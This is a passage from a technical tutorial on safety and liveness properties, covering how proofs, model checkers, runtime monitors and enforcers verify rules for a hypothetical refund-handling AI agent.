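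Comparing two logs can reveal a violation of observational determinism that neither log shows alone. Clarkson and Schneider extend safety and liveness to hyperproperties and prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, which parallels the 1985 theorem for properties.

The rule "send nothing out after reading a secret" is an ordinary safety property that can partly replace non-interference. It is stricter in that it also forbids messages unrelated to the secret, but weaker because an agent could still reveal the secret without sending a message, for example through the amount of a refund.

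**Rates across many runs.** Companies often promise an average response time, and Clarkson and Schneider distinguish two versions of this promise. "The mean response time *in each run* is under one second" is a property of single runs, because each run either meets it or does not. If the mean is instead taken *over all runs*, the promise is a property of the whole set of runs, because fast runs can offset slow ones. Removing the fast runs can then make a compliant agent noncompliant.

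Benchmark scores, such as the conformance scores Kamath and colleagues reported, are also rates across runs. A rule such as "confirm the customer's identity first" is a safety property, which each run either satisfies or violates. But "conform in at least 95% of runs" is a requirement on the agent as a whole, and making it precise usually means treating the rate as a probability.

Budgets can combine both kinds of requirement. Foster proposes that an agent's budget may cover money, time, computation and risk, where risk is the probability of an unrecoverable error. A limit on spending is a safety property because a log can show that the agent has overspent. A log cannot show that the probability of an error was too high, since an agent may take a reckless risk without an error occurring, or suffer an error that was very unlikely.

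Even a rate within a single run can fall outside the hierarchy. One example is the requirement that, in the long run, replies make up at least half of all events. This means that for every positive tolerance, the share of replies must eventually stay above one half minus that tolerance. The requirement is an intersection of infinitely many persistence properties, and it lies above all six classes. It is still a set of runs, but linear temporal logic cannot express it.

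## Proving safety and liveness before deployment

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every run an agent can produce, but someone must first write down which steps the agent can take. For an agent built on a language model, people usually describe the software around the model and assume that the model may choose any action the software permits.

Suppose the refund software handles one request at a time and moves it through four stages, starting in *idle*.

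| Stage | Possible events |
|---|---|
| idle | wait (stay in idle), request (go to asked) |
| asked | wait (stay in asked), approve (go to approved) |
| approved | wait (stay in approved), pay (go to paid) |
| paid | wait (stay in paid), reply (go to idle) |

### An invariant for the payment rule

The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes the bad event. For the shop's stricter payment rule, which demands a fresh approval for each payment, this condition works:

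If the stage is *approved*, an approval has come since the last payment.

The agent starts in *idle*, where the condition is trivially true. Only two steps end in *approved*. The approval itself makes the condition true, and waiting in *approved* changes nothing. The bad event cannot happen because the agent can pay only in *approved*, where the invariant guarantees a fresh approval.

By induction, no run, however long, contains an unapproved payment. Manna and Pnueli point out that someone using this method never has to carry out the induction, because it is part of the method's justification. The user checks only the start and the individual steps.

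Finding an invariant is often harder than checking one. A candidate can be true in every state the agent can reach and still fail the check on steps, because that check covers every state that satisfies the candidate, including unreachable ones. For example, "no unapproved payment has happened so far" is true in every reachable state, but also in an unreachable state where the stage is *approved*, nobody has approved anything and the agent has paid nothing. A payment from that state would make the candidate false, so the check fails. Adding the condition that links the stage to an approval rules out that state.

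### A ranking function for the reply

An invariant cannot prove that every request eventually gets a reply, because an agent can wait forever without violating it. The proof has to show progress, which it can do with a *ranking function* that gives each state a value measuring how far away the good event is. The value must keep falling until the good event happens, and the values must have a *well-founded* order, meaning that no sequence of them can fall forever. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … meet this condition, but the positive fractions do not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … never stops falling.

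For the refund agent, the rank can be the number of events still needed: 3 in *asked*, 2 in *approved*, 1 in *paid* and 0 in *idle*. An approval, a payment and a reply each lower the rank by one. A wait leaves it unchanged, and the agent in the table can wait forever, so the proof needs another assumption. That assumption is weak fairness, under which a step that stays possible eventually happens. Each of the three events, once possible, stays possible until it happens, so the rank must fall to 0 and the customer gets a reply. The next request raises the rank to 3 again, but this does not affect the proof because the requirement applies to each request separately.

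Some proofs need a rank with more than one number. Suppose the supervisor, when approving a refund, can split it into any number of instalments. Before the approval, no fixed number bounds the steps left. The rank can instead be a pair, the stage value and the instalments left, compared by stage first and by instalments only when the stages are equal. The approval lowers the pair because it lowers the stage value, however many instalments it sets, and each later payment lowers the pair by reducing the instalments left. This proves that the reply eventually comes, even though no fixed deadline holds for all runs.

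Alpern and Schneider defined safety and liveness using only sets of runs, then found that the two classes are also proved in different ways, with invariants for safety and well-founded measures for liveness. They took this match as support for their division. Manna and Pnueli also found the match pleasing, but suggested that the difference in proof method is really between safety and everything else. The requirement (¬pay) U approve supports their suggestion. It is not a liveness property, yet its proof needs a ranking function as well as an invariant, to show that the approval comes.

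The measure also behaves differently for each class outside safety. For a guarantee property it has to fall until the good event happens once, and for a response property it may rise again each time the good event happens. For a persistence property such as "retries eventually stop", a suitable measure is the number of retries left, which falls at every retry and never rises.

### Searching for a counterexample

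If the model has finitely many states, a *model checker* can search them all automatically. For a safety property, it follows every possible step from the start and looks for a bad event. A violation is a finite path. For example, if a developer had mistakenly allowed payments in *asked*, the search would find "request, pay". If the search finishes without finding a violation, the set of states it visited is an invariant.

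A violation of a liveness property is an infinite path, but a search can still find one in a finite model. An infinite path through finitely many states must visit some state twice, and the agent can then repeat the steps between the two visits forever. The search therefore only needs to look for a path that leads into a loop and never reaches the goal, called a *lasso*. In the refund model, the path into the loop is a request, and the loop is a wait in *asked*. In a model with infinitely many states, a violation may not contain a loop. For example, an agent that numbers its retries may never return to an earlier state.

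Many tools could search for bad states but not for loops. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, showed how to use such tools for liveness anyway. For a requirement of the form "p eventually happens", they add two things to the model:

- **A saved state.** This memory starts empty. At any step, the model may guess that a loop begins here and save a copy of its current state. It can do this only once.
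- **A flag.** The flag starts off and switches on permanently when p happens.

The model checker then checks the safety property that the flag is on whenever the current state equals the saved one. For a single refund request, the model starts in *asked* and p is the reply. One possible guess is to save *asked* immediately. After a wait, the agent is in *asked* again with the flag off, so the check fails and the model checker reports the loop.

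The method misses no violation, because the search tries every guess and one of them saves a state on the loop. It also raises no false alarms, because a repeated state without p means the agent could go round the same loop forever.

"Eventually reply" is still a liveness property. A repeated state proves that a bad run exists, which is what a developer wants to know before deployment. But it does not prove that the run in a log is bad, because the agent could take a different step after returning to the earlier state.

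The price is a larger model. If the original has |S| states, the new one has

2 · |S| · (|S| + 1)

states, since each original state can occur with any saved state or none, and with the flag on or off. The four stages of the refund agent become 40 states, and a million states become about two trillion. Many of these may be unreachable, and model checkers that handle large sets of states together do not have to list them.

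Biere and colleagues measured the translation's overhead on the FireWire protocol that connected devices use to elect a leader. On correct models, the translated check took up to six times as much time and memory as a conventional liveness check. With four devices, for example, the time rose from 357 to 1,376 seconds. On models with a bug, finding the error took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, but the method could find the shortest counterexample. Later tools reduce the overhead by avoiding a single large translation. In *Avoiding the Shoals*, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues split a liveness check into a sequence of safety checks and use each refuted counterexample to narrow the search.

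### Fairness assumptions

The loop of waits in *asked* is a correct counterexample, but a developer may not regard it as a fault in the agent, because the supervisor in that run never approves anything. Under a *fairness assumption*, the model checker ignores such runs.

In an example from Biere and colleagues, two tasks each count from 0 to 7, but only one can take a turn at each step. Both reach 7 only if neither is shut out forever. To account for this, their translation adds a flag for each fairness assumption and reports a loop only if every assumption holds somewhere on it. Each added flag can double the number of states.

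Liveness proofs usually need fairness assumptions because most agents depend on people, tools or schedulers that could stall forever. Safety proofs seldom need them, because a fairness assumption normally excludes only infinite runs, and any finite log could still be the start of a fair run. If the model allows a log that contains an unapproved payment, the assumption doesn't rule it out. The exception is an assumption that is not machine closed with the model. For example, if the bank's service can fail permanently in the model, assuming that it always recovers hides any safety violation that happens after such a failure.

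For an unreliable tool, a typical assumption is that if the agent calls it infinitely often, it answers infinitely often:

G F call → G F answer

This assumption is enough to prove that an agent that keeps calling until it gets an answer will eventually get one. It does not prove the same for an agent that gives up after three calls, because all three can fail without violating the assumption.

A real tool can break the fairness assumption, for example if its provider shuts down. The liveness proof is still valid, but it does not cover that run, because it only showed that the customer gets a reply if the tool is fair. Since the assumption is a liveness property, nobody can tell from a log that the tool has broken it. The safety proof still holds if the model allowed the tool to stay silent. It may not hold if the tool fails in a way the model left out, such as making a payment and then reporting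 an error, which leads the agent to pay twice.

A developer can make the liveness proof less fragile by changing the agent. Suppose the agent abandons each call after a timeout and, after three failures, tells the customer that the refund is late. The number of calls left is then a ranking function, and the proof no longer depends on the bank. It still depends on the timeout and the reply channel working, but the shop is more likely to control those.

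### Checking workflow graphs

Many developers build agents as *workflow graphs*. The nodes are steps, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human review, and the edges show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs from four popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks them before deployment.

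The tool translates each rule into a finite automaton and searches the *product* of the graph and the automaton, where each state pairs a graph node with an automaton state. For the refund rule, the automaton would record whether an approval has come, so the payment node would be a violation only when paired with "not approved". The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, and the largest search in the study visited 24 pairs.

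The search follows every edge, so if the extracted graph is accurate, it finds every violation of the automaton. It may also raise false alarms, because it follows any edges that the language model would never choose in practice. In one workflow, it found a missing review that had not shown up in ten random runs.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, such as a draft email with no route to the step that sends it, and ten failed a rule requiring human approval. The team wrote the workflows and included defects on purpose, so the figures show what the tool can detect, not how common the defects are in deployed agents.

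The approval rule is also weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that the graph contain a human step somewhere, which could come after the payment. An optional stricter check removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach the payment tool. If it cannot, every route to a payment passes through a human step first, although the person at that step may not have approved the payment.

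The team also wrote 15 policies, all of which fit the tool's rule language. Since the same people designed the language, they acknowledge that they were unlikely to think of policies that did not fit. The language has seven forms and covers only safety properties, although some forms look like liveness properties:

| Form | Usual reading | What the automaton checks |
|---|---|---|
| a -> F b | after a, b eventually happens | a does not happen again until b has happened |
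| a U b | a until b, and b does happen | a until b, but b may never happen |
| a -> F[<=k] b | after a, b happens within k steps | the same |

An agent that drafts one email and never has it reviewed does not violate the policy "draft_email -> F human_review". Only a second draft would violate it. Xavier and colleagues state that a run without a violation satisfies "a U b", but a finite run of only a's is a counterexample. Of the three forms, only the one with a fixed limit can catch a single missing b.

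Another sample policy, "deploy -> F approve", puts the events in the wrong order for a rule about permission. An agent that deploys once without any approval passes, while one that gets an approval and then deploys twice fails. The language has no past-time "once" operator. When monitoring a live agent, a developer could express the intended rule by tagging every event except deployments with a label such as *other* and writing "other U approve". Because the automaton does not require an approval to occur, this is equivalent to (¬deploy) W approve.

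The tool's exit check has a similar gap. It tests whether every reachable node has some path to an exit. In branching-time logic this is AG EF exit, meaning that an exit always remains possible. The check doesn't establish the stronger property AF exit, meaning that the agent eventually exits on every run.

Suppose a refund workflow sends each draft reply to a reviewer, who either accepts it or returns it for another draft. The exit check passes because the reviewer can always accept. But the graph also contains a loop of drafts and rejections that the agent may never leave. Xavier and colleagues define runs as finite paths that end at an exit or a dead end, so their proofs about runs don't cover the case where the loop continues forever.

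To prove that the agent exits, the check would assume strong fairness, meaning that an agent that visits a node infinitely often takes each of that node's edges infinitely often. Nothing guarantees this for a language model, which may make the same choice every time. A limit of five drafts would be a better basis for a proof, with the number of drafts left as the ranking function.

### Learned certificates for neural controllers

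Engineers cannot search every state of a robot or vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously, so they look for a *certificate*, a function on states whose existence proves the property. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) explains how the certificates of control theory correspond to those of computer science. A *barrier function* serves as an invariant by separating the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. A *Lyapunov function*, which resembles a ranking function, falls as the system moves and is lowest at a target state.

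The resemblance is inexact because a Lyapunov function takes real values and can decrease forever without reaching its minimum. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, address this by defining the goal as a region around the target. A system that converges to the target must enter this region after a finite time and stay there. They call this requirement liveness, and in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy it is a persistence property, F G goal.

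Abate describes a method in which a neural network learns a candidate certificate from samples of the system's behaviour. A solver then searches for a state where the candidate violates a required condition. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none exists. The network's earlier errors don't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the final check. Abate is mainly interested in random systems, where certificates concern probabilities.

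Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, replaced the learned network with a language model that writes the certificate as a formula. In one example, a system with two coordinates starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the barrier function

B(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. All the starting states are inside this circle and all the unsafe ones are outside. On the circle itself, B rises at a rate of at least 0.3, so the controller pushes the system back inwards and it can never cross. Automatic solvers verified the other conditions but ran out of time on this last one, which contains a cosine. An AI agent then proved it in the proof checker Lean on the third attempt.

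The method verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the language model had only one try and no feedback. Cao and colleagues also rechecked the results of five earlier methods, which had verified 19 systems under their own conditions. Some of those conditions were looser than the mathematics requires. For example, some ignored a small area around the target or accepted approximate answers. Only 11 of the 19 results passed a strict check, so a controller reported as "verified" has not necessarily been proved correct.

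Even a strict proof applies only to the equations used to describe the system. Zhou and colleagues trained controllers for teams of robots and lines of vehicles, along with both kinds of certificate, and verified them on a learned model of the motion. To transfer the result to the original equations, they added a margin for the learned model's error, which they measured on a grid of sample points. The guarantee fails if the error is larger between those points.

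Other recent work extends certificates to more requirements or larger systems. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) used small neural networks as ranking functions under fairness assumptions for hardware designs, and the method scaled better than traditional model checkers. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) uses several functions together instead of one, for requirements up to all of linear temporal logic. The training method in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) produced controllers that provably reach their target from regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume achieved by earlier methods.

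For some controllers, checking the certificate for every state before deployment still takes too much computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate while the system runs, covering only the states the system could reach within a short time. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations of the certificate with little extra computation.

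## What a monitor can conclude from a run in progress

A monitor reads a single run as it happens. It needs no model of the agent, so a shop can monitor software it bought and cannot inspect. But the monitor can judge only that run, and only from the prefix it has seen so far.

### Three verdicts

After each event, a monitor for a property P can give one of three verdicts:

- *violated for good*, if no continuation of the log satisfies P (the log is a bad prefix)
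- *satisfied for good*, if every continuation satisfies P (the log is a *good prefix*)
- *not yet known*, if some continuations satisfy P and others violate it

The first two verdicts are final because no later event can change them. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart thought two values misleading, so they gave temporal logic this three-valued semantics in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. For example, a payment before any approval permanently violates (¬pay) U approve, and an approval before any payment permanently satisfies it. Until one of these happens, the outcome is undecided, but a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would have to report one or the other anyway.

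Amjad and colleagues treat "not yet known" as the absence of a verdict, not as a third truth value. It would be an odd truth value, because the statuses of two requirements do not always determine the status of their disjunction. Before the first event, F reply, F ¬reply and F pay are all not yet known. But "F reply or F ¬reply" is already satisfied for good, because the first event must either be a reply or not be one, while "F reply or F pay" is still open. A developer who runs a separate monitor for each half of a requirement and combines the verdicts may therefore learn the answer later than necessary.

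The class of a property limits the verdicts its monitor can give. A monitor can report every violation of a safety property, but in general it cannot confirm that the agent complies. With a guarantee property, it can confirm every success but generally cannot report a failure. For "every request is eventually answered", it can neither confirm compliance nor report a violation, because any log can continue with replies to all requests or with a request that nobody answers.

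A monitor can confirm some safety properties while a run is still in progress. For example, once an approval has come before any payment, the run satisfies "never pay before approval" whatever happens next. But the monitor can't confirm the stricter rule that each payment needs a fresh approval at any point in the run, because the next two events could both be payments.

The table shows four monitors over the same ten events. The safety property is the stricter payment rule, and the guarantee property is F reply. The obligation property is "if the agent ever pays, a reply follows", or F pay → F (reply ∧ O pay), and the response property is G (request → F reply). A question mark means "not yet known".

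| | Event | Safety | Guarantee | Obligation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | approve | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | pay | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 4 | wait | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 5 | reply | ? | satisfied | satisfied | ? |
| 6 | request | ? | satisfied | satisfied | ? |
| 7 | wait | ? | satisfied | satisfied | ? |
| 8 | pay | violated | satisfied | satisfied | ? |
| 9 | reply | violated | satisfied | satisfied | ? |
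| 10 | wait | violated | satisfied | satisfied | ? |

Monitors for the persistence property "payments eventually stop" and the reactivity property "if requests never stop, replies never stop" would show a question mark in every row, as in the last column.

Bauer and colleagues build such monitors automatically from temporal-logic formulas. Each monitor is a finite-state machine that gives its final verdict at the earliest possible event, and no smaller deterministic machine gives the same verdicts. In the worst case, the construction is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But almost all the monitors for the specification patterns catalogued by Dwyer and colleagues had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

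### Monitorability

A monitor that can never reach a verdict wastes resources, so researchers wanted a test for whether a property is worth monitoring. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, credits the first formal version of the usual test to Pnueli and Zaks. A property P is *monitorable* if every log has some finite continuation that settles the matter:

∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S*: αβ is a good prefix or a bad prefix of P

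A log that no continuation can settle is called *ugly*, so a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

Every safety property passes the test. If all continuations of a log satisfy the property, the log is already a good prefix. Otherwise, some continuation violates the property, and following it far enough gives a bad prefix. Guarantee properties pass by the same argument with the verdicts swapped.

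Falcone and colleagues extended this to all obligation properties, which are Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties. They proved that any Boolean combination of monitorable properties is monitorable. If P and Q are both monitorable, any log has a continuation that settles P, and that longer log has a continuation that settles Q. Once both are settled, so are "P and Q", "P or Q" and "not P".

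Falcone and colleagues at first concluded that only the obligation properties were monitorable, an error that, as Bauer notes, they later corrected. Two of their own examples are response properties, which lie above the obligation properties in the hierarchy. Plain request–answer, G (request → F reply), is not monitorable, because every log is ugly. Adding a ban on a second request before the first is answered gives a requirement that is still a response property and not an obligation property. But this requirement is monitorable, because any log can continue with "request, request", which violates the ban.

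This gain is partly an artefact, because the only violation the monitor can now report is of the ban. If a customer writes once and the agent never answers, the log is request, wait, wait, … and the verdict stays "not yet known" forever, as before. In the refund shop, the ban even applies to the wrong party, since the customer sends the second request.

Any requirement can be made monitorable in the same way, by combining it with "never delete a record". Every log then has a continuation in which the agent deletes a record and so violates the combined requirement. Monitorability therefore does not show that a monitor can detect the failures its user cares about.

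*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) makes this explicit by classifying properties by what their monitors can guarantee. The minimum requirement is that a monitor be *sound*, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong, but a monitor that never gives a verdict is also sound. An *informative* monitor reaches a verdict on at least one run. A *persistently informative* monitor can still reach a verdict whatever has happened so far, which is the test above. A *violation-complete* monitor rejects every run that violates the property, and only safety properties have a monitor that is both sound and violation-complete. Request–answer with the ban has a persistently informative monitor but no violation-complete one. A shop that wants an alarm for every breach therefore needs a safety property.

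### Always, sometimes or never

Peled and Havelund, in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, ask two separate questions about a property. When a run violates it, does a finite log show this always, sometimes or never? And when a run satisfies it, does a finite log show that always, sometimes or never? "Always refutable" is another name for safety and "never refutable" for liveness, while "always confirmable" means guarantee. "Never confirmable" properties are the complements of liveness properties, and Peled and Havelund introduced the name *morbidity* for them. The two answers give nine combinations, and the refund agent can supply an example of each:

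| | Always confirmable | Sometimes confirmable | Never confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always refutable** | the next event is a reply | never pay before approval | a fresh approval for each payment |
| **Sometimes refutable** | no payment until approval, and approval comes | never pay before approval, and keep replying unless approval comes | answer every request, with no second request before the answer |
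| **Never refutable** | eventually reply | if the agent ever pays, a reply follows | answer every request |

For the requirement in the middle cell, a monitor can conclude that it is violated if payment comes before approval, and that it is satisfied if approval comes first. If neither ever happens, whether the requirement holds depends on whether the replies go on forever, which the monitor cannot determine from any log.

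When there are only finitely many kinds of event, any property that is always refutable and always confirmable is decided within some fixed number of events. If there were undecided logs of every length, some infinite run would have only undecided prefixes. This is impossible because the run either satisfies or violates the property, so one of its finite prefixes must confirm or refute it.

The five cells in the top row and the left column contain only monitorable properties, and the bottom right cell contains none. Each of the other three contains both monitorable and non-monitorable properties. For example, "answer every request, and never pay before approval" is in the same cell as request–answer with the ban, but it is not monitorable. A payment before any approval violates it. Once an approval has come first, though, the payment rule is permanently satisfied, and only the request–answer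 requirement remains, which no log can show to be satisfied or violated. Replacing the payment rule with its stricter version makes the combination monitorable, because an unapproved payment then always remains possible.

Peled and Havelund call a property *weakly monitorable* if some but not all of its prefixes are ugly, and argue that such properties are still worth monitoring. A shop would want to know about the early payment, but it also needs a monitor that stops once no verdict is possible.

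*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) combines two ordinary monitors into one that stops when it can no longer detect either a violation or a confirmation of the property. The first monitor checks the property's safety closure, which has the same bad prefixes as the property. Once the closure is permanently satisfied, a violation can no longer be detected. The second checks the guarantee kernel, which has the same good prefixes as the property. Once the kernel is permanently violated, the property can no longer be confirmed. For "answer every request, and never pay before approval", the kernel is empty, so confirmation is impossible from the start. The closure is just the payment rule, so the combined monitor stops at the first approval if no payment has come before it.

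Deciding in advance whether a formula is monitorable can take a lot of memory, and published results disagree on how much. Bauer concluded that the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Peled and Havelund concluded that it can grow exponentially, by showing that the problem is at least as hard as testing whether a formula expresses a liveness property. The second result is more reliable, because Bauer relied on an older estimate of the memory needed for the liveness test, which Kupferman and Vardi have since raised.

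### Four verdicts

The response column of the ten-event table has the same entry after event 5, when the agent has answered everyone, and after event 7, when a customer is waiting. Falcone and colleagues considered this loss of information a fault in the usual definition of monitorability. Under the definition they proposed instead, a property is monitorable with a given set of verdicts if every log that satisfies it so far gets a different verdict from every log that violates it so far.

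Three verdicts are too few for this purpose, even for some obligation properties. "If the agent ever pays, a reply follows" is true so far after event 2 and false so far after event 3, but the verdict is "not yet known" in both cases. Falcone and colleagues therefore split "not yet known" into *currently satisfied* and *currently violated*, a refinement that Bauer and colleagues had also used. With four verdicts, every reactivity property is monitorable in the new sense, including every property that linear temporal logic can express.

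This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the two new verdicts mark exactly the difference that a monitor must report under the definition. Aceto and colleagues refute another claim by Falcone and colleagues, that with fewer verdicts their definition picks out exactly the safety properties or exactly the guarantee properties.

The four-valued verdicts are easy to compute. For G (request → F reply), the monitor runs the automaton and reports "currently satisfied" in the state *clear* and "currently violated" in the state *pending*. The next table shows the ten-event run again, with the persistence property added.

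| Events | If it ever pays, a reply follows | Every request is answered | Payments eventually stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (request, approve) | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 3 (pay) | currently violated | currently violated | currently violated |
| 4 (wait) | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 5 (reply) | satisfied for good | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
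| 6–7 (request, wait) | satisfied for good | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 8 (pay) | satisfied for good | currently violated | currently violated |
| 9–10 (reply, wait) | satisfied for good | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |

In the middle column, "currently violated" means that at least one customer is waiting. This is useful to know before shutting the agent down or handing its work to someone else. It is a poor alarm because even a good agent gets this verdict after every request. The verdict is also the same after one wait as after a thousand. A monitor can distinguish these cases by counting the waits, but it is then checking a deadline.

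The last column is much less useful because it only records whether the latest event was a payment. Its verdicts also depend on how the user chooses to treat finite runs. Under the convention that a finished run continues with waits, a run that stops at event 3 *satisfies* "payments eventually stop", although the table lists it as currently violated. Falcone and colleagues require the user to specify which finite logs satisfy the property separately from which infinite runs do, so two users who agree on the infinite runs can still get different "current" verdicts. The final verdicts of the three-valued monitor don't depend on this choice.

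### Hidden and unreliable events

All of this assumes that the log is complete and correct. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) drops the assumption of completeness by defining verdicts in terms of what an observer knows. The verdict is "true" if the property holds on every run of the system that fits the observations so far, "false" if it fails on every such run, and a question mark otherwise.

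A monitor can reach more verdicts if it considers only the runs that the system can produce. It normally cannot confirm "never pay" during a run. But suppose the refund software is known to handle one request, by either paying or refusing, and then only wait. An observer who sees a refusal knows that no payment will come.

Hidden events can delay detection or make it impossible. Suppose the agent sometimes pays from the wrong account and the log does not record which account it used. If the bank sends an alert two steps after each such error and at no other time, the monitor detects every error two steps late. If the alert always comes eventually but can take arbitrarily long, the monitor still detects every error, but no fixed deadline holds for all runs. If the log looks the same with and without the error, no monitor can detect it.

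The log can also contain errors. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, consider four kinds: an event is repeated, lost, swapped with its neighbour, or replaced by a different event. They mention messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and drones whose lost telemetry causes spurious readings. For each kind of error, their logic can express which properties the error cannot affect and for which properties a monitor's verdict can still be trusted.

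The refund requirements differ a good deal in this respect:

- *Repetition.* If the log records one payment twice, the agent appears to break the fresh-approval rule. "Never pay before approval" and "eventually reply" are unaffected.
- *Loss.* A missing approval makes an innocent agent appear to break either payment rule. A missing reply only delays the confirmation of "eventually reply", or prevents it.
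- *Swapping.* "Approve, pay" can turn into "pay, approve", which breaks both payment rules. The order of events makes no difference to "eventually reply".
- *Replacement.* This can produce a false verdict for all three requirements. For example, a wait recorded as a reply falsely confirms "eventually reply".

An observer can trust the verdict "violated for good" only after checking that every log the errors could have turned into the observed one is a bad prefix. Ferguson and colleagues prove that the observer can consider the possible errors and the possible futures in either order, because errors affect only the part of the run already sent.

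When a language model decides whether an event occurred, its mistakes are likely to be replacement errors. A program can record a payment whenever the agent calls the payment tool, but it takes judgement to decide whether a supervisor's "fine, I suppose" is an approval, or whether a message to a customer answers the question. If a language model judges wrongly, the log will show an event that did not happen, or a wait in place of an event that did.

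Final verdicts make such mistakes costly. Suppose a model wrongly records a reply at one event in a thousand, independently each time. After a thousand events without a real reply, the chance that the monitor has already declared "eventually reply" satisfied for good is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and a monitor that stops at its first final verdict will never correct the error. A false "currently satisfied" does less lasting damage, because the next request changes the verdict again, though the customer whose reply the model imagined may go unnoticed until then. For the payment rule, the shop can avoid the problem by having the supervisor approve refunds with a button, so that both events in the rule come from software and neither depends on a model's reading of a message.

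## What a runtime enforcer can guarantee

A monitor reports an unapproved payment only after the money has left the shop. An enforcer can prevent the payment because it receives each action the agent attempts before it takes effect. It can then let the action through, delay it, drop it or add another.

The attempted actions form one run, and the actions that reach the world form another. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define the enforcement of a property P by two conditions:

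- *Soundness.* Whatever the agent attempts, the run that reaches the world satisfies P.
- *Transparency.* If the attempted run already satisfies P, it reaches the world unchanged.

If E(σ) is the run that reaches the world when the agent attempts σ, the two conditions are

E(σ) ∈ P for every run σ

E(σ) = σ for every run σ in P

Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. An enforcer that drops every action is sound for "never pay before approval", and one that allows every action is transparent for any property.

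"Unchanged" here means the same actions in the same order. For the refund agent, the comparison ignores waits, so a payment that arrives an hour late still counts as unchanged. A finite log is *acceptable* if a run that stops there satisfies P.

### Enforcers that can only halt the agent

In 2000, Fred Schneider studied enforcers that let every action through until they halt the agent for good. Ligatti and colleagues call them *truncation automata*. Schneider showed that they can enforce only safety properties, for the following reason:

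1. Take any run that violates P. The enforcer must halt it at some point, because otherwise the whole violating run would reach the world. Let α be the log up to and including the action that the enforcer refuses.
2. The enforcer had only α to go on, so it halts every run that begins with α.
3. If one of those runs satisfied P, halting it would break transparency. No continuation of α satisfies P, then, and α is a bad prefix.

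Every violation of P therefore has a bad prefix, so P is by definition a safety property. The requirement "every request eventually gets a reply" has no bad prefixes, so wherever the enforcer halted the agent, it would cut off some run in which the reply was about to come.

Ligatti and colleagues also proved a converse, that halting is enough to enforce any safety property if the empty log is acceptable and a program can decide whether any other finite log is acceptable. Their logs do not record waits, so the theorem does not cover safety properties such as "the next event is a reply", and halting a silent agent does not produce a reply.

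### Enforcers that can hold actions back

An *edit automaton* can also suppress the agent's actions and insert actions of its own. It can therefore suppress an action, store it, and insert it once the log becomes acceptable.

Suppose the shop lets the agent start a payment first and get it approved afterwards. The requirement is G (pay → F approve), a response property that no finite log can refute. An enforcer that can only halt cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can hold everything from the payment onwards and release it, in the original order, once the approval arrives:

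| Event | Log acceptable? | Still held | Released now |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | yes | nothing | request |
| pay | no | pay | nothing |
| reply | no | pay, reply | nothing |
| approve | yes | nothing | pay, reply, approve |
| pay | no | pay | nothing |

If the second approval never comes, the second payment never reaches the bank. But the enforcer also holds back everything the agent does after that payment, including replies to other customers.

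The method works for *infinite renewal properties*. P is a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes are acceptable:

∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∈ P ↔ σ[..i] is acceptable for infinitely many i

When a run satisfies such a property, its log keeps returning to an acceptable state, so the enforcer eventually releases every action. The enforcer releases a violating run only up to its last acceptable log. As with halting, the empty log must be acceptable, and a program must be able to decide whether any other finite log is.

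Every safety property is a renewal property, as are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. "The agent eventually stops" is not a renewal property. Every finite log satisfies it, so the enforcer would release each action as it came, even if the agent never stopped.

"Eventually reply" fails for a different reason. The empty log does not satisfy it, and if an agent attempts nothing, the enforcer has no actions to release. Ligatti and colleagues handle a similar requirement, that a program eventually perform an audit, by applying it only to programs that take at least one action.

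### Enforceable properties in the hierarchy

Falcone and colleagues concluded that the enforceable properties in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy are exactly the response properties, which include all safety, guarantee and obligation properties. A persistence or reactivity property is enforceable only if it is also a response property.

Their criterion is that every infinite run that violates the property must have a longest acceptable prefix, where the enforcer can stop. "Payments eventually stop" does not meet it. In the run "pay, reply, pay, reply, …", the log looks acceptable after each reply, so there is no longest acceptable prefix, and an enforcer that released events at those points would release the entire violating run. Blocking all payments after the tenth would be sound, but a run with eleven payments also satisfies the requirement, so the enforcer would not be transparent.

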